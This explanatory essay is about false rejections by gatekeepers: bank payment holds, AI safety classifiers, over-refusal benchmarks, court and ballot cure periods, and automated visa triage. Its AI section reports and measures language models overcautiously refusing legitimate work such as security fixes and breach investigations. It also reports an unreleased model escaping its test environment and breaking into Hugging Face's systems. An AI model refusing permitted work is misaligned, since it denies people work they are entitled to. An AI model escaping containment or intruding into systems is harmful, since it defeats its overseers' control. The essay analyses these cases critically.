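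A quick human review is better than either automatic choice. Suppose the review costs £20, has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. If the bank holds the payment when no reviewer answers in time, and the chance of fraud is 10%, the expected loss is about £4,000.

RBS had a month to carry out such a review before Mrs W lost the property. A bank should ask when the money for a house is due and prioritise the case accordingly. The UK's four-day limit is the same whether a payment is due today or next week. A bank can even notify the customer the day after the purchase has collapsed and still meet its duty to notify.

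Banks can also warn customers to pay early. In one case, a house buyer asked Barclays weeks in advance how to pay, and staff assured him that the money would arrive on the day he sent it. He sent it on 28 March 2025, but the recipient's bank held it for compliance checks until 1 April, and the seller's solicitors charged him £5,481.95 for the delay. In decision *DRN-5917432*, the Financial Ombudsman Service ordered Barclays to reimburse that sum and pay £100 for distress, because it had never warned him that the other bank might hold the payment. He said that with a warning he would have paid a couple of weeks earlier.

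Customers usually can't recover their losses if the bank had good grounds for the hold. In January 2025, a New Zealand bank delayed a customer's $500,000 gold purchase for four days, and a change in exchange rates cost him $5,000. He had fallen for a scam a week earlier. In *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer's instructions over fraud concerns* (2026), the Banking Ombudsman found that the bank's suspicion was reasonable and that it did not owe him the $5,000. He accepted the bank's offer of $1,500 for lost interest and poor service. The UK rule likewise makes a bank liable for interest and charges that result directly from a delay, but not for wider losses such as a missed investment.

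There is a reasonable case for limiting liability in this way, since a bank that had to pay for every honest purchase it delayed might let more frauds through. But a bank that sets its threshold by its own liability will hold far too many payments. Suppose it must refund a fraud victim in full but owes an honest buyer only £200 in charges. It would save money by holding any £213,000 payment with more than about a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, which is half the average fraud rate for all payments in the earlier example.

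A UK bank must have reasonable grounds to delay a payment, so it cannot lawfully hold payments on thin evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority also expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually sent it, and to provide this data on request. Those records could reveal a bank that routinely holds payments without good evidence.

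## How often do language models refuse legitimate requests, and what can they do instead?

A bank that doubts a payment can phone the customer, but a chatbot has to respond within seconds, usually without knowing who sent the request or why, and with no reviewer to consult. A false rejection by a language model, in which it refuses a legitimate request, is called an over-refusal.

### Two layers that can reject a request

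The first layer is the model itself. Developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, but it can generalise from the wrong features of its training examples. If most of the training requests that mention killing are harmful, the model may refuse to help a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer.

The second layer consists of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them on its most capable systems. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe on Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check.

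Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, so it deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic also counts errors more narrowly than a user would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model, defines a false positive as blocking a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block virology research for the general public, so blocking a virologist's honest question doesn't count as a false positive, though she loses as much as if it did. The company's false-positive rate can therefore fall a long way without helping her.

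### How developers measure over-refusal

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the first widely used test, XSTest. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as the question about killing a process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with its standard instructions.

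OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), is much larger, with 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and other models removed any that were still harmful. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, which suggests that many developers had changed how readily their models refuse without making them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

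The same trade-off appears in Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic found that it refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. But Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still handling harmful requests safely, and that Fable 5's rates were also very low. Fable 5.1 rarely refused legitimate requests either, although it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

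These results describe only the first layer, since Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the additional safeguards it applies in production. It tested the classifiers separately, on cyber-related sessions from older models that a language model had identified as purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. People who work in security are turned away more often than the near-zero rate in Fable 5.1's over-refusal results suggests.

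### What a single test prompt leaves out

A benchmark of this kind counts every refusal equally. It doesn't record whether the user has a deadline, whether they can get the answer elsewhere, or what they lose without it. Suppose one model refuses 10 of 1,000 legitimate requests, all from people who can rephrase the question tomorrow, at a loss of 1 unit each. Another model refuses 2 of the same 1,000, both from engineers trying to stop an attack, at a loss of 40 units each. The second model's refusals do eight times as much harm in total, even though its over-refusal rate is a fifth of the first model's.

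Refusal rates on single prompts also understate the risk for AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1 step in 1,000, independently each time, a 100-step task has a 9.5% chance of being interrupted at least once. The user may then lose the whole task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, in a computer-use test, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through a task after a harmless request.

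### Models that answer when they should ask or decline

Language models already answer too readily in some situations, so training them to answer everything would be a poor way to eliminate over-refusal. Gupta, in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, gave four models 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Each called for a clarifying question, a refusal or a referral to someone else. Depending on the model, 58.0% to 98.8% of the responses gave a substantive answer instead.

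Gupta also ran the prompts with an instruction to seek clarification, which reduced the problem in only one model, GPT-4.1-mini. In the original analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to refuse a run of ambiguous prompts. A revised analysis ran each prompt in a separate session and showed that earlier prompts in the conversation had caused those refusals, but the over-compliance remained. These models are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may do better.

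Researchers wrote one set of prompts to provoke refusals and the other to provoke careless answers, so the results don't show how often either error occurs in ordinary use, or that over-compliance is more common. They do show that the two errors need different remedies. A model that refuses the programmer's question has misread a clear request, while one that answers an incomplete question has failed to notice missing information. In gatekeeping, the second error could mean scoring an application without noticing that a page is missing.

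### Refusals during an emergency

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face asked its main commercial language model to help investigate the breach, the model refused. The company switched to a model it could run itself, which delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations don't have the expertise to make this switch at short notice.

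Bianco writes for Cisco's security business, which sells incident response, and doesn't say how long the delay lasted or what harm it caused. Still, the case shows how a false rejection can do irreversible harm, since investigators can't get lost time back. Their requests are likely to look suspicious because investigating a breach often means handling the attacker's code.

Less dramatic cases are probably more common. In ./techtipsy's angry post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The known flaw stayed open until the developer fixed it with another model, which is an awkward outcome for a safeguard. One person's complaint can't show how often this happens.

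Anthropic offers two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, for people whose legitimate work its safeguards affect. Approved users get models with fewer restrictions. According to ./techtipsy, applicants to the cybersecurity programme must show identity documents, give up any exemption from data retention, and wait several business days for a reply, which may be a rejection. If an attack begins on a Friday evening, an application sent that night will probably get no answer before the middle of the following week, so q in the deferral formula is zero.

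Verification therefore works only for people who apply before they need it. The EU takes the same approach to instant payments, where banks screen their customers every day instead of during the ten-second transfer. Advance verification suits a hospital's security team, which can predict that it will face an attack one day, but does little for a small firm that learns of the restriction when the model stops. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded, but in September the less restricted Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

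Legitimate users can be rejected when a gatekeeper has not prepared a check it needs, as happened at Anthropic in June. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Every eligible American user was falsely rejected for almost three weeks, until access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

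### Why developers accept false rejections

The main argument for refusing is that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports tests showing that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Harmful and beneficial work also look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from the study of snake venom. Well-resourced attackers know this and present their requests as ordinary research.

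Suppose that wrongly refusing a biology question does 1 unit of harm and that helping with a weapon does 1,000,000. The rejection threshold is then about a one-in-a-million chance that the user is building a weapon. If two in a million such questions come from people building weapons, a developer should refuse them all, even though the other 999,998 come from users who have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic also argues that blocking almost all biology questions let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. Compared with waiting, the block left biologists no worse off, since they would not have had Fable 5 during the delay either, and everyone else gained. This is a good argument for a temporary block, but it weakens as people come to rely on the model, because an engineer who has built a security process around it loses something when it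 refuses.

Whether a refusal is justified also depends on how much harm it prevents. When Amazon researchers reported a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier to close the gap, which it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, A in the threshold formula is close to zero for that request, and refusing it mostly harms legitimate users. Anthropic argues that blocking low-risk requests creates a margin that protects more dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. That may be right, but it is a reason to measure how much protection the margin adds. The complaint by ./techtipsy that criminals simply use other models is strongest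 for the routine work inside that margin.

### Partial answers and clarifying questions

A model that doubts a request can give a partial answer instead of refusing. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method for this called safe completions. Earlier training taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. Safe completions instead bases the reward on the model's answer. Answers that break the safety rules get little or no reward, however useful they are, and among safe answers, more helpful ones get more. A model can therefore do well by giving general information, leaving out the dangerous detail and suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it trained this way, was both safer and more helpful than its earlier model o3 on requests that could be used for good or harm.

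A partial answer can help someone under time pressure if it includes what they need. An engineer who finds a strange program on a server needs to know what it does and how to isolate the machine. A model can explain both without writing a working attack, and the engineer can start at once. A partial answer that omits what the user needs may be worse than a refusal, because they may use up their remaining time finding that out.

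In a live conversation, the user can answer a clarifying question within a minute. Asking works well when a fact is missing, such as which version of a program the user runs. It is much less useful when the model doubts the user's intent, since an attacker can also claim to own the target server. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which helps both honest and dishonest users.

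### Rerouting to a less capable model

Anthropic chose a third response for Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

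That average can hide large differences between kinds of work. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 sessions concern security, and the classifier reroutes 38 of them along with 10 of the other 960. It then reroutes 4.8% of sessions overall, but 95% of security sessions and about 1% of the rest. If one of the 1,000 sessions comes from an attacker, at least 47 of the 48 rerouted sessions are legitimate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* charts results from independent testers in which Fable 5's rerouting rate reached 100% on ProgramBench and varied on the other tests.

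Anthropic has since changed the safeguards several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless requests flagged in routine coding |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology reroutings |
| 1 September | Launch of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
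| 9 November | Launch of Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) is the source of the last figure and adds that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the old ones. Multiplying these reductions would not give a current rate, because they cover different subjects and count different things. But false rejections clearly fell a long way in five months.

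Part of the improvement came from defining more carefully what the classifier should block. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the rules, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. Another part came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in a program's source code, which mainly helps defenders. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because the people searching those are more often attackers without access to the source code.

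Rerouting reduces the harm from a false rejection. In the last hour of the invented case, the harm from a false rejection is 40 and from a false acceptance 10, so the threshold is 0.80. If the weaker model gives a legitimate user 80% of the value and a malicious one no help, the harm from a false rejection falls to 8 and the threshold to 0.44. The developer can then reroute requests that are less likely to be malicious. Rerouting doesn't help if the weaker model also refuses, as ./techtipsy says the older Claude model tended to do.

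Rerouting could also cause problems when a model screens applications. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but customers who build their own software on the model must set up the rerouting themselves. If a funder used Fable 5.2 to screen proposals, the safeguards might block a virology proposal, and without a fallback that applicant would get no assessment. With a fallback, another model would judge the virology proposal while Fable 5.2 judged the history proposals, so the funder would have to test the calibration of both models.

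Users also need to know when a model limits its answers. Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on requests about developing advanced AI models, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company later made the limits visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits are especially harmful close to a deadline, because a user who gets a poor answer without an explanation has no reason to look for a better one elsewhere.

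### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic published a full new version of its constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly, including in December 2025. The table compares those two versions.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | An unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and too much caution is a real risk | Assume good intentions and refuse only where the rules require it |
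| Irreversible acts | Consider whether a harm can be reversed, and pause before destructive steps | Weigh how costly and irreversible a mistake would be against the cost of asking first |
| Emergencies | If life is at risk, always give basic safety information or refer the user to emergency services | Direct people in imminent danger to emergency help |
| Telling users | Always say what the model can't help with, though not necessarily why | Be open about not complying, and don't quietly do a worse job |

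Both companies recognize that refusal has downsides, which puts them closer to the threshold formula than to the engineers who block every action on timeout. But they discuss irreversibility mainly in terms of actions the model takes, such as deleting files. Their guidance, like the scales for AI agents, is harder to apply to a rejection that becomes permanent because the model did nothing until 5pm.

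Anthropic's guidance comes closer to covering deadlines. It asks its models to avoid losing time while waiting for a person during long tasks, for instance by finding a way to ask someone, making choices clear and reversible, and continuing with other work in the meantime. OpenAI's comparison between the harm of a mistake and the burden of asking could also cover a deadline, if the model counts a late answer as part of that burden.

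### A screening model an hour before closing

Suppose a funder uses a language model to screen applications for a call that closes at 5pm. The funder has told the model to reject incomplete applications. The model can pass a case to staff but can't extend the deadline. At 4pm, it screens an application that seems to lack a letter from the host university, although an unclearly named file might be that letter. The model estimates a 60% chance that the application is ineligible.

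Under either company's principles, the model should not extend the deadline or change the criteria. An operator may set rules like these without explaining them, and the model has no authority to replace them. The model also must not record the letter as present when it isn't sure, since both companies prohibit this kind of deception. A funder that discovered one false entry, even one that some people would forgive a clerk for making out of kindness, could no longer rely on any of the model's records, including those that favour other applicants.

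If an applicant writes "please give me until tomorrow" in the application, the model should treat this as information, not as an instruction. OpenAI gives text inside documents no authority by default, and Anthropic takes a similar view. The request is still worth passing on, because a member of staff may be able to grant it.

Under Anthropic's principles, the model shouldn't reject the application merely because rejection seems cautious. It should alert staff at 4pm, tell them the call closes in an hour, and continue with the other applications. OpenAI's principles lead to much the same conclusion for different reasons. The instruction covers incomplete applications, but the funder probably did not mean it to cover a file with a confusing name. A mistake would be permanent and asking staff takes little effort, so the model should ask.

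The companies' principles give less guidance on what to tell the applicant. If the applicant is chatting with the model, Anthropic requires it to say what it can't help with, whatever the operator has instructed, so that the person can seek help elsewhere. But it doesn't have to say why. "I can't accept this application" would meet that requirement, but it would be almost useless to an applicant who needs to know at 4pm that a letter seems to be missing and that 60 minutes remain. A helpful model should give those details unless the funder has told it to keep its reasons confidential.

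Someone who applies through a web form is a third party whose document the model reads, not a user of the model. Anthropic asks its models to consider the interests of such people, but the guarantee about telling users doesn't clearly extend to them. Many real gates work this way, so the strongest protection is missing where applicants have the least chance to notice a mistake. A funder can fix this by letting the model send a short notice that names the missing document and the closing time.

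If a benefits office used a Claude model to screen claims and an applicant wrote in the chat that they had run out of insulin, the model should give emergency information even if the office had told it to discuss only the form. The emergency would not give it authority to approve the claim. If the same sentence appeared in an uploaded form, nobody would be there to read the model's advice, so the useful response would be an urgent alert to staff.

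If nobody has replied by 4.59pm, rejecting the application has an expected loss of 16 and accepting it for full review has an expected loss of 6, but no instruction permits the model to act on this comparison. Anthropic's preference for reversible choices favours accepting the application, provided staff can still turn it down later, whereas the instruction to reject incomplete applications favours rejecting it. OpenAI's emphasis on what the developer probably intended could support either choice, depending on what the model infers about the funder.

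Two funders with the same instructions could therefore get different outcomes, and so could two applicants to the same funder. The funder should decide the timeout default before the call opens and put it in ordinary code instead of the model's instructions. The code also has to start the timeout period, because a screening model may never flag the missing letter, given how readily Gupta's models answered defective prompts. A simple check for required documents should therefore run before the model reads anything.

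## What can a gate do instead of issuing a final rejection?

At 4.59pm the funder's software has to accept or reject a submission, because nobody has given it a third option. Banks, by contrast, can hold a payment for a few days, and AI companies can pass a request to a weaker model. Tax agencies, election offices, courts and visa offices have other alternatives to a final rejection, many of them older than the software that now screens submissions.

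### Cure periods

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives people extra time to correct an electronic tax return that its computers reject, for instance because of a mistyped Social Security number. Thomson Reuters' *Federal electronic filing perfection period* lists five calendar days for an individual's return and ten for most business returns. If the corrected return arrives within that time, the IRS treats it as filed on time. According to the tax software company Drake Software, the taxpayer can try more than once, but gets no extra days if the first attempt was late.

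KSM's *Axcess Tax* (2023), a help page for people who prepare returns, explains that individuals get the five days only if the IRS rejects the return on the due date itself. Someone whose return is rejected on 14 April has one day to resubmit it electronically, while someone rejected on 15 April has until the 20th. The earlier filer can still mail a paper return, since Drake Software gives the paper deadline as the due date or ten days after the rejection notice, whichever is later. A period that always ran from the notice would be simpler and fairer.

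US election offices do something similar for mail ballots. If the signature on the envelope is missing or doesn't match the one on file, the office may notify the voter, who can then confirm that the ballot is theirs. In the 2024 general election, more than 585,000 mail ballots entered this process and more than half of them were counted, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Report* (2025). Offices rejected 584,463 mail ballots that year, or 1.2%, according to Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2024*. The two totals are close by coincidence. The second includes ballots rejected for any reason, such as lateness, and excludes those that voters corrected. Without the correction process, the number of rejected ballots would have been at least about 50% higher.

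The table shows how often voters in four places fixed the problem. The figures come from the Nevada Secretary of State (2024), the University of Washington's *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (2026), the City of San Francisco's *March 5, 2024, Presidential Primary Election* (2024) and a California Senate document on Orange County. Nevada's totals are unaudited. The San Francisco row and the first Orange County row include figures calculated from the published numbers.

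| Ballots with a signature problem | Number | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, November 2024 | 32,363 | 71% |
| Washington State, 2020 to 2024 | not given | about 60% |
| San Francisco, March 2024 | 893 | 57% |
| Orange County, November 2024, letter sent earlier | about 10,900 | about 59% |
| Orange County, November 2024, letter sent after election day | 10,653 | 38% |

Voters who heard about the problem after election day could still fix it but were much less likely to do so. Washington's counties reject any ballot still uncorrected when they certify the results, about two weeks after election day, according to the University of Washington's *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (2026). A cure period also does not help someone whose original submission was late. Of the 3,437 mail ballots that San Francisco did not count, 3,017 had missed the deadline, and the city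 lists no remedy for them.

These rates can change the threshold formula's result. Suppose that p = 0.6 in the last hour of the invented case, that the gate offers a cure period when it rejects, and that wrongly rejected applicants correct their submissions as often as Nevada's voters did. The expected loss from rejecting falls from 16 to 0.4 × 0.29 × 40, or about 4.6, which is less than the 6 for accepting, so the gate should reject. At the rate for Orange County's late letters, the loss from rejecting falls only to about 10, and the gate should still accept.

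Cure periods also help some people more than others. Orange County challenged 4.2% of ballots from voters under 30 and 0.8% of those from voters aged 65 and over, and the younger voters then corrected a smaller share of their challenged ballots (42% against 62%). A voter under 30 was therefore about eight times as likely as one aged 65 or over to lose a vote this way.

Correction rates depend partly on the election office. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Mail Ballots, Notice-and-Cure, and the 2024 Election* found rates from 20% to 70% across the state's counties and suggests that differences in how counties notify voters may explain the range. A University of Pennsylvania study of the same election found that voters who were told of an error and could fix it were much more likely to have their votes counted, according to Votebeat's *Study finds that ballot curing helps more mail ballots get counted*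 (2026).

The process puts the work on the voter even when the office made the mistake. Fortune (2024) reported that, in a lawsuit over a Maui election, six voters declared that nothing was wrong with the signatures the county had called deficient. The county disputed the case. Asking an applicant to "correct" a valid document that the gate misread may achieve nothing, so the applicant also needs a way to reply that the document was right.

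A cure period suits defects that someone can fix in a few days without gaining an advantage, such as a missing letter or signature. It would have barely helped the applicants CRANE turned down, because the tool was judging their proposals, and they could only have fixed a low score by writing a different proposal.

### Accept first, object later

A court can accept a defective filing immediately and deal with its defects afterwards, so that the filer doesn't have to rush to correct it before a deadline. Since 1991, a US federal court rule, now numbered 5(d)(4), has forbidden clerks to refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. Some courts had told their clerks to reject such papers. The drafting committee objected that this "exposes litigants to the hazards of time bars" (deadlines for suing) and that enforcing rules of form was a judge's job. In its note, printed with the rule in the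 U.S. Code (2009), the committee added that a clerk may still tell people that a paper is defective.

Federal courts can still insist on proper form. Under the District of Delaware's *Local Rule 5.1.2*, the court may tell the filer that it will take no action on a paper until the filer corrects it. Under a local bankruptcy rule, *Rule 400. Form of Papers Filed*, the clerk takes improper papers to a judge, who promptly decides whether to strike them. The filer keeps the original filing date in the meantime. The drawback is that staff must handle some badly prepared papers. The protection also fails if a judge strikes a paper after the deadline without letting the filer replace it.

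California's state courts take the opposite approach. *Rule 2.118. Acceptance of papers for filing* bars clerks from accepting papers that break format rules, with exceptions for handwriting, ink colour and slightly wrong font sizes. According to the Daily Journal's *Death by rejection*, a clerk who rejects an urgent application because one declaration was not in a separate PDF effectively cancels the emergency hearing.

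Other state courts have had to decide whether a corrected filing should keep the date of the rejected one. The table lists six such cases, three from the Iowa Supreme Court's *Carlson v. Second Succession, LLC* (2022) and three from the Illinois State Bar Association's *E-Filing* (2025). In all six, the first attempt was on time and the corrected one was late.

| Case | First attempt | Defect | Did the original date stand? |
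|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs* (Iowa, 2016) | Last day | Wrong case type, no address | Yes |
| *Toney* (Iowa, 2021) | Before the deadline | Social Security number left visible | Yes |
| *Carlson* (Iowa, 2022) | Five days early | No date of birth | No |
| *Davis* (Illinois, 2020) | Last day, 10.32am | Lawyer's code missing from a box | Yes |
| *O'Gara* (Illinois, 2022) | Last day, 11.52pm | Wrong filing type, fee unpaid | No |
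| *Kilpatrick* (Illinois, 2023) | Last day, 1.06pm | Law firm's number instead of the lawyer's | No |

Patricia Carlson's lawyer filed her personal injury suit on a Friday evening. On Monday afternoon, the clerk emailed the papers back with a note asking for a date of birth or Social Security number. The time limit for suing ran out on Wednesday, and the lawyer refiled on Thursday. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled against Carlson by six votes to one. The majority contrasted her case with *Jacobs* and *Toney*, where the clerk rejected the papers after the deadline, too late for anyone to refile in time, and the filers corrected them within about an hour. Carlson's lawyer had two days to refile before the deadline but didn't. The majority also regarded a missing date of birth as a major error, because the law requires the date and the clerk needs it to identify the parties.

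Justice Appel, dissenting, considered the error an inconsequential mistake on a cover sheet that the court uses only for administration. The claim itself had arrived on time, and nobody argued that the delay had harmed the defendants. The majority was right that a rejection does less harm while there is time to fix it. But Carlson permanently lost her claim over a date of birth, and the court gained almost nothing by refusing to back-date a filing that was one day late.

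The outcomes of the Illinois cases depended on how good the excuse was. The court forgave the lawyer in *Davis* partly because the electronic filing system was two weeks old and the box was confusing. By the time of *Kilpatrick*, the system had been running for years, and the court considered the error avoidable. In May 2025 the Illinois Supreme Court (2025) removed this test. Its new rule required judges to back-date a corrected filing if the filer applied within five court days. The corrected document could contain no other changes, so filers could not use the time to improve their case.

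Illinois adopted a cure period, but it doesn't help anyone who takes a week to read the rejection email. The federal rule, which has clerks accept defective papers, protects that person too. The extra burden would probably be modest, since Illinois clerks reject only about 5% of filings.

An opponent may also try to exploit the gap between submission and acceptance. One defendant asked the Missouri Court of Appeals (2015) to order the dismissal of a lawsuit, arguing that the electronic petition had arrived too late. The court refused. An operator can prevent such disputes by recording when a submission arrives, before any software assesses it, so that the submission date does not depend on how quickly the gate works or what it decides.

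### Provisional acceptance

Rule 5(d)(4) concerns form, but an operator can also postpone its judgement of the merits. It can accept a submission provisionally and keep the power to revoke that acceptance after review. For example, a funder could send every borderline application to its panel on the understanding that staff may still remove ineligible ones.

Accepting a submission provisionally lowers A, the loss from a false acceptance. If easy revocation reduces A from 10 to 2 in the invented case, the rejection threshold in the last hour rises from 0.80 to 40/42, or about 0.95. For a submission that is 90% likely to be bad, the expected loss is 1.8 for accepting it provisionally, 4 for rejecting it and 9 for accepting it outright.

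That figure depends on somebody doing the review, because provisional acceptance without review is the same as final acceptance. An A of 2 might consist of 1 unit for checking and revoking a bad submission, plus 1 unit of expected harm from a 10% chance that reviewers miss it and the full 10 units of harm follow. If reviewers miss half of the bad submissions, A is 6 and the threshold is 0.87, so the gate should reject the submission with p = 0.9 after all.

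Revoking an acceptance can also do more harm than an early refusal. If a researcher has already hired an assistant, or a tenant has given up another flat, revocation leaves them worse off than before they applied. In an extreme case, Michigan demanded, often wrongly, that people repay unemployment benefits it had already granted. So the operator should tell people that the acceptance is provisional, what could cause it to be revoked, and the deadline for revoking it.

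Provisional acceptance works best when it admits someone to a process, such as a panel review or a court case. It works badly when it gives someone the last available place or money they will spend, because the operator then can't revoke it without causing somebody a loss.

### Approval by default

Some laws treat an authority's silence as approval. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, a business that applies for a licence generally receives it automatically if the authority misses its own deadline, unless an overriding public interest justifies a different arrangement. In the US, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders it to wait. The agency can also halt the trial later, so its silence is a kind of provisional acceptance. Under English planning law, if a council doesn't decide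 on time, the applicant gets only the right to appeal, as if the council had refused.

Approval by default protects applicants from delays they didn't cause, and it gives the authority a reason to hire enough staff. Suppose reviewers have left 100 cases undecided when a call closes, and 30 of them are bad. With the invented losses of 40 units for a wrong rejection and 10 for a wrong approval, refusing all 100 does 70 × 40 = 2,800 units of harm, and approving them all does 30 × 10 = 300. But if each bad approval would do 400 units of harm to outsiders, approving them all does 12,000. Approving every undecided case is therefore suitable only where a wrong approval does limited harm or the authority can revoke it. Even then, the gate can do better by holding back the cases it rates above the threshold.

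Approval by default can fail in two less obvious ways. An authority that is about to miss the time limit may refuse every application it has no time to read, and those refusals would still meet the limit. And under the Services Directive, the time limit starts only when the applicant has supplied all the documents. If a gate wrongly marks an application as incomplete, as it might when a letter is in an unclearly named file, the time limit never starts, and the authority can stay silent indefinitely without the application being approved.

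### Machines that may approve but not refuse

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), tries to prevent false rejections by not letting software reject anyone. It began using automated triage for visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and IRCC (2022) announced its extension to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The software approves straightforward applications for eligibility and sends the others to an officer. An officer also checks the approved ones for security concerns and other admissibility problems, and makes the final decision on every application.

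According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), none of its tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and officers learn in training that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites IRCC's official impact assessment as showing that the department also withholds the software's rules and analysis from the officers who decide.

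The main benefit is speed for routine cases. MyConsultant's *IRCC Officers Using Advanced Data Analytics to sort and process TRVs*, a secondary source, reports that the software sorted routine files 87% faster than officers did alone. The department planned to use the time saved on difficult files, so that everyone would wait less.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined a related programme for people in Canada sponsored by a spouse or partner. Applications that the tool passed took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5. Almost all applications from Haitian citizens went to manual processing, and those applicants waited twice as long for a decision. The department knew that manual cases were taking longer but had no plan to reduce the gap, and it never monitored whether the tool had shortened waiting times for everyone.

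These figures don't show that the tool made anyone wait longer than before. Manual cases may be more complicated, and the gap could have opened because the easy cases sped up. But the department could not show that the manual cases had benefited, although that was part of its argument for the tool. The audit also didn't cover visitor visas.

A long wait can do as much harm as a refusal. Das and colleagues compared the impact assessment for visitor visas, which rates the effects as moderate and reversible, with applicants' posts on Reddit. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for a birth in November, after the department had refused their earlier application. Another applicant had a job offer that would not stay open. Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts collected were specifically about visitor visas, and people with problems are more likely to post, so the study can't show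 how common such losses are. It also can't show whether the software caused any of them. It does show that some of these losses can't be reversed, since a visa granted after the birth would come too late for the parents to be there.

Lawyers also worry about how officers see the applications the software doesn't approve. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, argues that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse a file once a system has flagged it as high-risk. She cites internal figures suggesting officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. The department replies that officers treat everyone consistently, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and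 can ask for reconsideration.

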